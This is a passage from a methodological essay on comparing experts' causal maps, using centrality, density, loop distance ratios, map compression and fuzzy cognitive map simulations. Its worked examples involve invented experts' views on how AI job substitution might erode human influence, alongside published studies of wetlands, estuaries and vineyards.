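Closeness centrality also takes indirect connections into account. *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students* (2025), a study of word associations, defines it as the inverse of the average shortest distance from a concept to the others. If $d(i,j)$ is the smallest number of links between $i$ and $j$, closeness is

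$$C_i=\frac{n-1}{\sum_{j\neq i}d(i,j)}$$

Causal links have a direction, unlike the links in that study, so the researcher has to decide whether a path may run against the arrows. If paths must follow the arrows, no path leads from human influence to any other concept in the three experts' maps, so it has no closeness score. The values below are based on paths that can run in either direction.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a concept lies on the shortest path from one concept to another:

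$$B_v=\sum_{s\neq v\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, following the arrows, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. The score leaves out pairs with no path between them. A high score suggests that the person sees many effects as passing through the concept.

Katz centrality gives a concept credit for its causes, for the causes of those causes, and so on, with less credit for each further step:

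$$x_j=1+\alpha\sum_i|a_{ij}|\,x_i$$

Every concept starts with 1 point and gains a fraction $\alpha$ of the score of each concept that links to it. $\alpha$ has to be small enough that scores don't grow without limit around loops. For these three maps, any value below 1 works, and the table uses 0.5.

| Concept | Degree, Experts 1 and 2 | Degree, Expert 3 | Closeness, Experts 1 and 2 | Closeness, Expert 3 | Betweenness, Experts 1 and 2 | Betweenness, Expert 3 | Katz, Experts 1 and 2 | Katz, Expert 3 |
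|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| AI substitution | 3 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 8 | 4 | 2.53 | 2.00 |
| Bargaining power | 2 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 8 | 3 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| State responsiveness | 3 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 8 | 3 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| Limits on AI | 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 3 | 3 | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| Human influence | 1 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 2.07 | 4.50 |
| AI reliability | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

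In Expert 3's map, human influence has the highest degree, closeness and Katz scores because four of the eight links point to it. But its betweenness is 0 because no link leaves it, so no path can run through it. Which concept Expert 3 considers most important therefore depends on whether "most important" means the outcome with the most causes or the step that the most effects pass through.

In Expert 1's map, by contrast, bargaining power has only two links, but its betweenness ties for the highest because substitution affects other factors only through it. Its betweenness falls from 8 to 3 in Expert 3's map, partly because Expert 3 also links substitution directly to human influence. This is a real difference between the two experts, but degree centrality alone would give a misleading impression of it, because bargaining power has more links in Expert 3's map.

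Experts 1 and 2 have identical scores for every concept on all four measures. None of the formulas uses signs, so the measures can't detect a disagreement about a sign. Counting plus and minus links separately would detect it in this case, because state responsiveness has one incoming plus link in Expert 1's map and one incoming minus link in Expert 2's. But the counts would be the same in both maps if two experts agreed that responsiveness had one cause that raised it and one that lowered it, and disagreed about which was which.

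### Central for opposite reasons

This happens with real maps too. Vasslides and Jensen interviewed 42 people about Barnegat Bay, a New Jersey estuary with serious nutrient pollution. The group included 19 scientists, 11 managers from public agencies, six members of environmental groups and six local people, including fishermen and long-time residents. Each person drew a map and rated every link low, medium or high, which the researchers coded as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

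Average density was between 0.08 and 0.11 in all four groups, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.129). With only six people in two of the groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The groups also largely agreed on what was central. Property development had the highest degree centrality for the managers and local people, and the second highest, after nutrients, for the scientists and environmental groups.

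Vasslides and Jensen then used each group's combined map to predict what would happen if development stayed low. The economic value of the bay fell in the maps of the environmental groups and local people but rose in the managers' map. The managers, who regulate the use of fish, crabs and other wildlife, linked less development to more wildlife, and more wildlife to more income from harvests and recreation. The environmental groups had included social factors such as taxes and land prices, which often connected development to higher economic value. The groups could agree that development was one of the most important things to manage and still disagree about whether restricting it would make the area richer or poorer.

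Degree centrality adds incoming and outgoing links together, so it can also hide differences in their direction. Seagrass was one of the main shared concepts in the Barnegat Bay maps. The scientists gave it an in-degree twice its out-degree, so they mostly thought of it as something that other things affect. Local people gave it a somewhat higher out-degree than in-degree, so they thought of it slightly more as a cause. Experts on AI could differ in the same way about state responsiveness. One might think of it mainly as something AI erodes and another as the main protection against AI, yet both could give it the same centrality. Reporting in-degree and out-degree separately would show this difference and requires no extra data.

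### Why density falls as maps grow

Density falls with longer lists of concepts for the same reason that distance ratios do: the cells multiply faster than the links. If a map has $k$ links per concept on average, it has $kn$ links, and its density is

$$D=\frac{kn}{n(n-1)}=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

So if $k$ stays the same, doubling the number of concepts roughly halves the density. Suppose Expert 1 adds two concepts to her map, each with a single link. She now has eight links among eight concepts, and her density has dropped from 0.20 to 8/56, or 0.14, even though she has kept all her earlier beliefs and added two.

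The effect is large in practice. Özesmi and Tan, in *Cognitive Maps of Complex Systems Show Hierarchical Structure and Scale-Free Properties*, merged people's maps of 12 subjects, ranging from lakes to car dealerships. The smallest merged map had 32 concepts and a density of 0.114, while the largest had 253 concepts and a density of 0.018. The largest map was less dense even though it had more links per concept (4.6, compared with 3.5 in the smallest). The number of links per concept isn't a perfect replacement for density, though. It was highest, at 9.2, in the map that merged the most people (152), probably in part because each extra person can add links between concepts that others have already named.

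Map size also affects one of the clearest group differences in this literature. Özesmi collected 31 maps of the Kızılırmak Delta, a wetland on Turkey's Black Sea coast where villagers, conservation organisations and the government disagreed about plans for a national park. Özesmi compared the 15 villagers with a combined group of 14 officials, seven from conservation organisations and seven from government.

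| Average per map | Villagers | Officials |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Concepts | 21.9 | 16.8 |
| Links | 28.1 | 30.4 |
| Density | 0.065 | 0.164 |
| Drivers | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Receivers | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The officials' maps were significantly denser (p = 0.015, one-tailed), which Özesmi took as a sign of structural complexity. But both groups drew about the same number of links, and the villagers spread theirs over five more concepts. A map with the villagers' average numbers of concepts and links has a density of 0.061, compared with 0.115 for the officials' averages. If the villagers had drawn the same number of links among 16.8 concepts, the officials' average, their density would have been 0.106, close to the officials' 0.115. The officials' published average density is higher, at 0.164, probably because a few very dense maps raised it (the standard deviation is 0.146). Most of the difference between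 typical maps therefore seems to come from the villagers naming more concepts.

The difference in drivers is more informative. Özesmi concluded that the villagers faced many forces they couldn't control, and recommended that conservation projects address these. The villagers' most frequently mentioned drivers were mainly about farming, such as pesticides, fertiliser and government subsidies, which fits Özesmi's interpretation better than the idea that the villagers' arguments were poorly developed. However, the list of drivers supports this interpretation much more than the count does.

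### How questioning changes the scores

Özesmi warns against comparing these scores between studies, because they depend on how long the interview lasts and how skilled the interviewer is. The delta interviews took between 45 minutes and four hours. Within that study, four of the seven government maps came from coding interviews, while the other officials and the villagers drew their maps directly. This difference could have affected the comparison of densities in either direction.

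*Ecological Models Based on People's Knowledge* reports an average of 23 concepts and 37 links per map across six earlier studies, whose sessions took 40 to 90 minutes on average. That implies a density of about 0.07, roughly a third of Expert 1's. Because her map has only six concepts, this difference doesn't show that she sees AI as more interconnected than those people saw their lakes and wetlands.

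How someone asks about links also matters. Hodgkinson and colleagues found that pairwise questions produce more elaborate maps, and a recent study of automated mapping fits that finding. In *InsightFlow*, Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues (2026) had clinicians draw causal maps of patients' problems from 46 therapy transcripts, and had a small language model, Llama-3 8B, map the same transcripts. The clinicians traced causes backwards and forwards from each problem, while the model first listed the factors and then judged possible links one pair at a time.

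The model's maps had an average density of 0.29, compared with about 0.25 for the clinicians. They also contained an average of 1.06 triangles (three concepts that are all linked to one another), compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the two sets of clinicians' maps. The clinicians' maps were more chain-like, which could be because the model identified more connections. But asking about each pair separately can also encourage direct links between concepts that a person would connect through an intermediate step. Gupta and colleagues did not ask clinicians the same pairwise questions, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

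If a researcher used a language model to extract a map from one expert's essays and interviewed another expert in person, any difference in density between their maps would be close to meaningless. Using the same procedure for everyone helps, but an expert who is willing to keep going longer can still end up with a denser map than one who holds the same beliefs and stops sooner.

### Using centrality to choose the next question

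Nadkarni and Narayanan (2008), in *Validity of the structural properties of text-based causal maps*, tested whether scores for a map's structure reflect characteristics of the person who drew it. They found that a map's complexity reflected knowledge of the subject, not a general tendency to think in complicated ways. Their centrality score, which measures how hierarchical a whole map is, was related to cognitive ability. Both scores predicted students' performance, but cognitive ability did not. This is decent evidence that a map's structure contains information about the person who drew it, although people who know a subject well can be on either side of a dispute about it.

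Centrality is also a reasonable guide to what someone attends to. Pyrko and Dörfler, in *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, stress that a map captures only selected thoughts about one problem at the time of mapping, but the selection is informative. If an expert who could mention anything about AI connects half of what they mention to the labour market, an interviewer should probably ask about the labour market next.

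In Özesmi and Tan's merged maps, a few concepts had many links and most had very few. A researcher with a large panel could therefore cover much of the map with a manageable number of questions by asking about the most-linked concepts. Individual people's maps did not consistently have this shape. Merging may produce some of it, since links from many people accumulate on the concepts they share. The most-linked concepts are a good place to start with a group, but they may not be the ones that matter most to a particular expert.

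Vasslides and Jensen used centrality to judge where agreement would take the most work. The scientists and environmental groups gave similar centralities to a wide range of concepts, while the managers and local people differed from them and from each other. Vasslides and Jensen therefore advised setting aside extra effort for the managers and local people. Centrality seems a sensible guide to which concepts each group pays attention to, but it is less reliable for finding who disagrees. The individual maps of local people and environmental groups barely overlapped when compared by centrality, yet the two groups' combined maps led to the same conclusion about development and economic value.

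The centrality of human influence differs widely across the three experts' maps. Expert 3's map has four links to it and Expert 1's has one, so the researcher can ask Expert 1 whether she rejects the other three links or never considered them.

Experts 1 and 2 have identical scores, so the scores don't show where they disagree. The researcher could still start from the concepts with the most links, AI substitution and state responsiveness, and ask both experts to explain every link there. The three links at substitution would reveal no disagreement, but the links at responsiveness include the one whose sign they dispute. However, once both matrices are filled in for the same six concepts, subtracting one from the other finds that link immediately. Centrality is more useful earlier, when the experts are still choosing their concepts and the interviewer has time to ask about only some of them.

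## Feedback loops and level of detail

The link that Experts 1 and 2 dispute matters more because it is part of a feedback loop, but subtracting the matrices gives its cell the same weight as any other. The measures so far don't account for loops. They also work poorly when experts describe the same process in different amounts of detail.

### One sign out of four

The loop in the experts' maps has four links. Changing the sign of any one link switches the loop between reinforcing and balancing, and changing a second sign switches it back. An expert who disagreed with Expert 1 about two signs in the loop would be 4/60, or 0.067, away from her. That is twice as far as Expert 2, yet this expert would agree with her that the loop is reinforcing. An expert who agreed with Expert 1 about every link in the loop but thought that reliable AI reduces substitution, a link outside the loop, would be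 0.033 away from her, the same distance as Expert 2.

A missing link can matter just as much. In the smaller of the two business models that Schaffernicht and Groesser compared, two of the four loops pass through the link from capacity to performance. Removing that link would break both loops but raise the model's distance from the larger model by only about half a percentage point from 10.84%. Schaffernicht and Groesser conclude that links in loops probably deserve more weight than links outside them. Neither the distance ratio nor the closeness method gives links in loops this extra weight.

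### Distance at three levels

Two years later, Schaffernicht and Grösser (also spelled Groesser) extended the distance ratio to include loops and delays in *A Comprehensive Method for Comparing Mental Models of Dynamic Systems* (2011). Their method compares two maps at the level of elements, individual loops and the whole model, with a separate ratio for each level.

Like the ordinary distance ratio, the **element distance ratio** compares concepts and links, but it also takes delays into account, because two experts can agree about every sign and still disagree about which effects are slow. Groesser, in *Mental Model of Dynamic Systems*, defines a link as delayed if its effect lags behind the cause. Schaffernicht and Fürstenau, in *Exploring the mutual benefits of collaboration between Concept Mapping and System Dynamics*, distinguish four types of link: plus, delayed plus, minus and delayed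 minus.

Delays could matter a great deal for disempowerment. If the governments in Expert 2's map respond to weakened workers within a year or two, they may tighten the limits on AI before substitution has gone far. If they take twenty years, AI may have taken over most work, and people may have lost the means to make governments keep their promises. Two experts could both draw Expert 2's map and still give very different probabilities of disempowerment, only because they assume different delays.

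The **loop distance ratio** compares a loop in one map with its counterpart in the other. It covers the concepts and links in the two loops, their signs and their delays. The formula below is a simplified version for the invented experts, not the published one:

$$L=\frac{e+s+t}{3}$$

Here $e$ is the summed difference between the two loops' links, divided by the largest possible difference. $s$ is 1 if one loop is reinforcing and the other balancing, and 0 otherwise. $t$ is the share of links whose delay the experts disagree about.

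For Experts 1 and 2, three links match and one has opposite signs, so $e$ is 2/8, or 0.25. The loops are of different types, so $s$ is 1. No expert marked a delay, so $t$ is 0. The loop distance is 1.25/3, or 0.42. Experts 1 and 3 have the same loop, so their loop distance is 0.

| Pair | Distance ratio | Loop distance, simplified |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Experts 1 and 2 | 0.033 | 0.42 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 0.067 | 0 |
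| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Experts 1 and 3 are now the closest pair, and Expert 2 is equally far from both of them. The ordinary distance ratio gives this ranking only when δ is high enough, but the loop distance gives it whatever weights the researcher gives $e$ and $s$.

The **model distance ratio** compares the full sets of loops in two maps. A simplified version could average the loop distances, assigning a distance of 1 to any loop without a counterpart. Since each expert's map has only one loop, the simplified version would give the same results as the table.

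But adding a single link can create several loops. Suppose Expert 3 decides that people with influence use it to restrict AI, and adds a plus link from human influence to limits on AI. This creates three new loops, because substitution affects human influence directly, through bargaining power, and through bargaining power and then responsiveness. If Expert 1's map has no counterpart for any of them, the model distance between Experts 1 and 3 rises from 0 to 3/4. They would then be much further apart than Experts 1 and 2, even though they still agree about the original loop.

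All three new loops are reinforcing. In each, AI weakens people's position, which loosens the limits on AI. A researcher might reasonably treat them as versions of Expert 1's existing loop, which would make the model distance much smaller. The result therefore depends heavily on how the researcher matches loops.

Calculating all these ratios by hand would take too long in a large study, so Schaffernicht and Groesser developed SEXTANT, a set of algorithms that automates most of the steps in comparing maps. Researchers still have to judge which loops are equivalent. They intended SEXTANT for comparing one person's maps at different times to see what the person has learned, and for comparing novices' maps with an expert's map, which serves as the standard. A panel of AI experts has no such standard, so a large distance between two experts' maps doesn't indicate which expert is mistaken.

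### When two loops count as the same

Schaffernicht and Groesser found the same four loops in both business models. Each has the same type in both but more links in the larger model, so matching loops between models takes judgement.

| Loop | Type | Links in the smaller model | Links in the larger model |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|
| Growth engine | Reinforcing | 2 | 7 |
| Customer response | Balancing | 3 | 4 |
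| Capital investment | Balancing | 4 | 6 |
| Floating goal | Reinforcing | 5 | 7 |

In the smaller model's growth engine, demand leads to "growing action", which leads to more demand. The larger model breaks this action into steps. Customer orders add to the backlog, which raises the number of orders the company fills. Filling orders brings in revenue and increases the sales budget, so the company hires more salespeople, who bring in more orders. The two versions describe the same process, although they have no links in common.

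If two loops had to contain exactly the same concepts to match, these models would have no loops in common. Schaffernicht and Groesser instead classify all four loops as present in both models but modified, and calculate a loop similarity of 100%. The larger model also has a fifth loop, between the order backlog and the rate at which the company fills orders. Schaffernicht and Groesser exclude it because it follows mechanically from how a backlog works. That seems sensible, but it is another judgement that affects the score.

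Comparing loops does avoid one problem with comparing links. Two models can name the same concept in opposite directions, such as "performance perceived by customers" in the smaller model and "customers' perception of delivery delay" in the larger one. If Expert 1 had drawn "state indifference to citizens" instead of "state responsiveness to citizens", all three links at that concept would have the opposite sign. A researcher who matched the two concepts without noticing the reversal would calculate a distance of 6/60, or 0.10, between this map and her original one. The loop would still be reinforcing, because two of the changed signs are in it and cancel out.

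Matching loops by their general meaning can also hide a disagreement. In Expert 1's loop, AI loosens its own limits by weakening workers. Another expert might think AI makes companies rich and they spend the money lobbying against limits. Both loops are reinforcing, and a researcher could label both "AI erodes its own limits". But stronger unions would help in the first case and might do little in the second, where restricting corporate lobbying would be more useful. A researcher trying to find the mechanism behind a disagreement should therefore count these loops as different.

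### Loops that nobody mentioned

People can also describe every link in a loop without noticing that the links form one. *Shed light on dark feedback loops!* (Schaffernicht, 2017) examined the maps of nine vineyard executives in Chile's Maule region. The maps contained 50 loops, but only three of the executives recognised any, and those three recognised five in total.

Schaffernicht found the other 45 using what system dynamics researchers call the shortest independent loop set. A map can contain far more loops than anyone could examine, since longer loops are often combinations of shorter ones. A map of six concepts with all 30 possible links would have 409 loops. The method therefore starts with the shortest loops and adds others only until every link that belongs to a loop is in at least one of them. In the six-concept map, the 15 loops that each connect just two concepts would be enough.

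The existing method and software use only the loops that people recognise, which can distort the comparison. One of the executives recognised only two of the 13 loops in their map, and another recognised only one of 14. None of these three recognised loops matched across the two maps, so the loop distance between the executives would be 100%. When Schaffernicht included the unrecognised loops, he found some that he considered equivalent.

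Even specialists can get the type of a loop wrong. Schaffernicht compares two executives' maps and treats a loop through price, revenue, profitability and production in one as equivalent to a loop through profits, profitability and production in the other. He lists the second loop as balancing in one table and reinforcing in another. The first loop is reinforcing, so the two are either much alike or of opposite types, depending on which table is right. Software that multiplied the signs of a loop's links would at least apply the same rule every time.

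It is unclear whether an unnoticed loop counts as one of a person's beliefs. Groesser points out that without feedback, a person expects change to come from outside events, whereas with feedback the system can produce change by itself. Expert 1's map would be the same whether or not she had noticed her loop, but her forecast might differ. If she had never noticed it, she might expect AI substitution to rise only as long as AI became more reliable, whereas if she had, she might expect substitution to keep rising even if reliability levelled off.

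A researcher could find out by tracing the loop with her and asking whether she agrees it works that way. Schaffernicht recommends showing people their diagram during the interview, partly because they may leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. He thinks this is unlikely to influence experienced executives. It may be more likely to influence experts on AI, whose views on a new subject could be less settled, so it would be wise to record their forecasts before showing them their loops.

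### An expert who adds a step

Loops also show differences in detail most clearly. A fourth invented expert gives a simpler example than the growth engine. Expert 4 agrees with Expert 1 about everything, but adds that workers' bargaining power affects the state through **voter pressure**, meaning how strongly voters push the government to act for them. He therefore replaces Expert 1's link from bargaining power to responsiveness with two plus links, one from bargaining power to voter pressure and one from voter pressure to responsiveness.

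Expert 4's map differs from Expert 1's in three cells, because it lacks her direct link and has two links that hers doesn't. With seven concepts, one of them unshared, the denominator is 72. If cells that are empty in both maps don't count as differences (γ = 1), the distance ratio is 3/72, or 0.042. Expert 2 contradicts Expert 1, yet the distance between their maps is smaller, at 0.033.

Expert 4 is also 0.042 away from Expert 2, so the ratio puts him the same distance from the person he agrees with and the person he disagrees with. The Jaccard index with signs has a similar problem. Experts 1 and 4 score 5/8, or 0.63, while Experts 1 and 2 score 0.71.

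Other values of γ don't solve this. With γ at 0, the researcher ignores voter pressure, and Expert 4 is 1/60 (0.017) away from both Expert 1 and Expert 2. With γ at 2, Expert 4 is 13/72 (0.18) away from both.

The effect grows with each added step. Suppose another expert agreed with Expert 1 but spelled out one intermediate step for each of the four links in the loop. With γ at 1, the distance between them would be 12/120, or 0.10, the same as between Experts 2 and 3. Experts are likely to go into the most detail about their own fields. A political scientist might give five steps between bargaining power and responsiveness where an economist gives one, and a researcher could easily mistake this difference in detail for a disagreement between disciplines.

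*Mental model comparison*, a 2016 conference paper, identifies this problem and a related one. If one expert thinks that bargaining power affects responsiveness and another thinks that responsiveness affects bargaining power, the ratio counts two unrelated differences. Both experts see a connection between the two concepts, but the distance between their maps is the same as if they had drawn links in different parts of the map.

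### Replacing a path with one link

One way to avoid the problem is to agree on a level of detail before the interviews. But nobody can later analyse details that the interviews didn't collect, as Schaffernicht and Grösser (2024) point out in *Mental models of dynamic systems are different*. Their solution is to let people describe as much as they like, and then to simplify the maps.

The researcher first chooses the concepts to keep. In the version that Schaffernicht describes, a concept stays if it meets any of four conditions:

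- At least a minimum number of people mention it.
- It is characteristic of one person's thinking.
- It is an input or an output in at least one map.
- Without it, some loop would shrink to a single concept.

The researcher then removes the other concepts and replaces each path that ran through them with one link. The sign of the new link is the product of the signs along the path. If the path has $k$ links with signs $s_1,\dots,s_k$, the new link has

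$$\text{sign}=s_1\times s_2\times\dots\times s_k\qquad \text{weight}=\frac{1}{k}$$

It also keeps information about delays. For example, one path in the vineyard study ran from innovation to new wines to differentiation. Without "new wines", the path becomes a single plus link from innovation to differentiation with a weight of 0.5.

The researcher can remove voter pressure from Expert 4's map because it is neither an input nor an output, only one person mentions it, and the loop has four other concepts. Multiplying the plus signs of its two links gives a plus link from bargaining power to responsiveness. The map is then the same as Expert 1's, so the distance between the two falls from 0.042 to 0. Expert 2's map is still 0.033 away from both.

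This works only if the researcher doesn't consider voter pressure characteristic of Expert 4's thinking. Otherwise, voter pressure stays in the map and the distance remains 0.042. Treating the weight as the strength of the link would also be an error, though a small one. It would put Expert 4 at a distance of 0.5/60, or 0.008, from Expert 1, but describing an effect in two steps doesn't mean that someone thinks it is half as strong.

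Schaffernicht's nine executives each talked for an hour about the future of the region's wine industry and how they were running their vineyard. Their original maps contained 446 different concepts and 2,087 links. Compression reduced these to 219 different concepts and 551 links, and each person's map then had an average of 39 concepts and 61 links.

An important disagreement was still visible after compression. Three of the executives tended to think the market set the price of wine, while the other six thought their own decisions could influence it. Only 32 of the 551 links appeared in both groups' maps. The study shows that the method makes long interviews manageable, but Schaffernicht doesn't report the distances between the executives' maps before and after compression, so we can't tell how much of the apparent disagreement came from differences in detail.

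A related proposal, *Absent or distant?*, keeps the intermediate steps but compares whole chains of links, using a reference model with a standard length for each chain. This also requires deciding how much detail is normal.

### What compression hides

Schaffernicht and Grösser write that compression preserves all relevant structural information. A compressed map still shows which of the remaining concepts affect one another, but experts can also disagree about the steps that compression removes.

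Suppose a fifth expert also includes voter pressure but gives both of its links a minus sign. This expert thinks that workers who lose bargaining power use their votes to put more pressure on the government, which then becomes defensive and responds less. Minus times minus is plus, so after compression this map is identical to Expert 4's, even though the two experts disagree about both links. Expert 4 would expect helping voters organise to make the state more responsive, while the fifth expert would expect it to make the state less responsive.

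If the experts disagreed about only one of the two signs, their compressed links would have opposite signs. The researcher could see that they disagreed about how bargaining power affects the state, but would have to go back to the full maps to find out which step they disputed.

Compression can also exaggerate how much experts disagree, because one dispute may be counted several times. If a removed concept has two incoming and three outgoing links, the researcher has to replace those five links with six, one for each route through the concept. A dispute about the sign of one incoming link then shows up in three of the new links.

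People may also have good reasons for the level of detail they choose. According to Kinney and Lombrozo's *Building compressed causal models of the world*, people's causal models reflect a trade-off between being simple and being informative. Expert 4 may mention voter pressure because he thinks the effect depends on free elections. His compressed map would then agree with Expert 1's about democracies, but he might not accept her link in a country where votes don't count.

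The most serious problem arises when two paths with opposite signs connect the same concepts. Suppose an expert thinks that bargaining power makes strikes more threatening, which makes the state more responsive, but also reduces hardship, which makes the state less responsive because fewer people need help. The first path is positive and the second is negative. If the researcher removes both strikes and hardship, the two paths have to share one cell.

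Adding them gives 0, as if the expert saw no connection between bargaining power and the state. Adding the weighted links also gives 0 here, but only because both paths have two links. If the expert had described the hardship path in three steps, the sum would be 1/2 − 1/3, or +1/6, and the map would have Expert 1's reinforcing loop. If the strike path had three steps instead, the sum would be −1/6, and the map would have Expert 2's balancing loop. The result would then depend on which path the expert described in more steps, which is the kind of dependence compression is meant to remove.

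The researcher can avoid this by checking for paths with opposite signs before removing any concepts, and keeping at least one concept from each of those paths. With strikes and hardship still in the map, the two effects stay in separate cells, as Sterman recommends for ambiguous links. The researcher can then ask Experts 1 and 2 about each effect separately.

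## Comparing what the maps predict

A researcher can run two experts' maps and compare the results instead of the links. Maps that describe the same process in different amounts of detail can then produce the same result, and a disagreement over the sign of a single link can produce very different results if that sign determines what happens to human influence.

A fuzzy cognitive map is a causal map that can be run in this way. Its links have strengths from −1 to 1, and each concept has a value that changes step by step. The engineer Bart Kosko introduced the method in 1986. The first published example was a map of Middle East stability, which Kosko drew from a 1982 newspaper article by Henry Kissinger (Osoba and Kosko 2019, *Beyond DAGs*).

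### How a map runs

At each step, every concept adds up the influences on it. If $x_i(t)$ is the value of concept $i$ at step $t$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from $i$ to $j$, then

$$x_j(t+1)=f\Big(\sum_i x_i(t)\,w_{ij}\Big)$$

The squashing function $f$ keeps the result within a fixed range. The simplest version turns a concept on (1) if the sum is positive and off (0) if it isn't. A three-valued version returns −1, 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the sum. Smooth versions include the logistic curve, which runs from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1.

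The researcher repeats the step until a pattern appears. If the values stop changing, the map has reached a fixed point. If it keeps repeating the same series of states, it is in a limit cycle. A map with on/off or three-valued concepts always ends in one or the other, because it has a limited number of possible states (729 for six three-valued concepts) and must eventually return to one of them. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2021) notes that smooth functions can also produce chaotic behaviour that never repeats.

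Osoba and Kosko illustrate this with a small map of dolphins and sharks. If the researcher switches the shark on for one step, which is called pulsing, the dolphins cluster together and flee, then tire, then rest, and the resting dolphins attract another shark. These four steps repeat as a limit cycle. If the researcher keeps the shark switched on throughout, the map settles into a different cycle, in which the dolphins never rest. Holding a concept at a fixed value like this is called clamping, and it is the usual way to ask what would happen if some condition persisted.

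### The three experts' predictions

In the three experts' maps, the values −1, 0 and 1 stand for a fall, no change and a rise compared with today. Every link has a strength of −1 or 1, and $f$ is the three-valued function. AI substitution stays at 1, and everything else starts at 0.

In Expert 1's map, bargaining power falls to −1 after one step and state responsiveness after two. After three steps, limits on AI and human influence also reach −1, and nothing changes after that. Expert 2's map has the same first step, but then responsiveness rises to 1, and limits on AI and human influence later rise to 1 as well. In Expert 3's map, human influence falls immediately because of the direct link from substitution, and the other concepts change as they do in Expert 1's map.

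| Concept | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| AI substitution (held) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Workers' bargaining power | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| State responsiveness | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Limits on AI deployment | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Human influence | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| AI reliability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Experts 1 and 2 are the closest pair by the distance ratio and have identical centrality scores, but their predictions disagree on three of the four concepts that change. Experts 1 and 3 differ in four links but make identical predictions. Expert 4, who added voter pressure, also makes the same predictions, although his map takes one more step to reach them.

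However, this run doesn't test the feedback loop. Substitution is held at 1, so the link from limits to substitution has no effect. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) makes the same point about statistical models with feedback, where fixing a variable removes the equation that determined it and so breaks the return path.

The researcher can test the loop by no longer holding substitution fixed once the other concepts have settled. Nothing changes in the maps of Experts 1 and 3, because the loosened limits keep substitution at 1. In Expert 2's map, the tightened limits push substitution down to −1, and every concept except reliability then swings between −1 and 1 in a cycle of eight steps. Since disempowerment is a lasting loss of influence, this second run is closer to what the experts disagree about.

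### Distance between settled states

The predictions also depend on which concept the researcher holds fixed. Suppose AI reliability stays at 1 instead, while everything else starts at 0 and can change. In Expert 1's map, substitution rises and human influence falls, as before. In Expert 3's map, reliability affects only human influence, which rises, so these two experts now disagree about its direction. Expert 2's map enters an eight-step cycle in which substitution rises, the state tightens the limits, substitution returns to 0, and the limits relax. Human influence alternates between 1 and 0 as the cycle repeats.

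To put a number on such differences, a researcher can use a formula from Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*. It measures the distance between the states that two maps settle into:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert x^A(t_A+k)-x^B(t_B+k)\big\rVert^2}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the longer cycle, and a fixed point counts as a cycle of one step. At each step, the researcher squares the difference in each concept's value and adds the squares. The distance is the square root of the average of these sums over the cycle. With substitution held at 1, Experts 1 and 2 differ by 2 on three concepts, so the distance is $\sqrt{12}$, or 3.46.

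| Pair | Substitution held at 1 | Reliability held at 1 |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Experts 1 and 2 | 3.46 | 2.92 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 3.46 | 1.58 |

Experts 1 and 3 make the closest predictions in one scenario, and Experts 2 and 3 do in the other. A single distance between two people's predictions therefore means little unless the researcher states the question. The first column is relevant to disputes about what happens once AI has taken over most work, and the second to disputes about whether making AI more reliable would help people.

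Adigun and colleagues developed the formula for a different purpose. They average several experts' maps, then adjust each expert's map with a rule modelled on Bayes' theorem. Next they average the adjusted maps and measure how far each one's settled states are from the average's. Experts whose maps are further away get more weight in a new average, on the grounds that their answers add more information. In one test on maps of stroke risk, switching on "age" in the ordinary average led to a state with no risk of stroke, while in the reweighted average the risk kept returning.

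The experts in this study are synthetic. Adigun and colleagues made seven random variations of a published map of 13 concepts related to stroke. Each link had a 10% chance of switching sign and a 10% chance of disappearing, and they also added a little noise to every cell. Even these modest changes gave the seven maps quite different sets of fixed points and cycles. But real experts differ because they have different theories, and the study doesn't show whether the distance would pick out disputes they would recognise.

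Before anyone uses the formula to compare people, it also needs to be changed to use the starting points $t_A$ and $t_B$ that minimize the distance, so that identical maps have a distance of 0. Adigun and colleagues use the starting points that maximize it. If two people both drew Expert 2's map, that would match the high half of one cycle with the low half of the other. With reliability held at 1, the two people would be 2.24 apart, further than Experts 2 and 3.

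### Averaging several experts' maps

A researcher who wants a single prediction from a whole panel can average the strength of each link across the experts' maps and run the averaged map. For Experts 1 and 2, the plus and minus on the link from bargaining power to state responsiveness average to 0. With substitution held at 1, their averaged map predicts that bargaining power will fall while responsiveness, limits and human influence stay the same, which neither expert believes. Averaging all three experts' maps gives the link a strength of 1/3, and the resulting predictions are the same as those of Experts 1 and 3, so Expert 2's objection no longer shows.

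Osoba and Kosko recommend averaging the maps. They argue that as the number of experts grows, the average map approaches that of the population they come from, provided they are roughly a random sample of it. This is a reasonable way to estimate what experts believe on average, but if they are split into two camps, the average can be a position that no one holds, however many experts are included.

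### How much the strengths matter

People often find it hard to say whether a link has a strength of 0.4 or 0.7. Osoba and Kosko note that experts are much more likely to agree about signs than about strengths, and that the same expert may give different strengths on different days. If predictions hardly depended on the strengths, the researcher could ask experts only for signs.

Osoba and Kosko tested this with a map of the "Thucydides trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's theory that war becomes more likely when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. The map covers US–China relations and has 17 concepts, including fear, national honour, nuclear weapons and economic interdependence. They chose the link strengths themselves from Allison's text. They then ran the map for every combination of inputs held on, once with these strengths and once with every strength replaced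 by 1 or −1.

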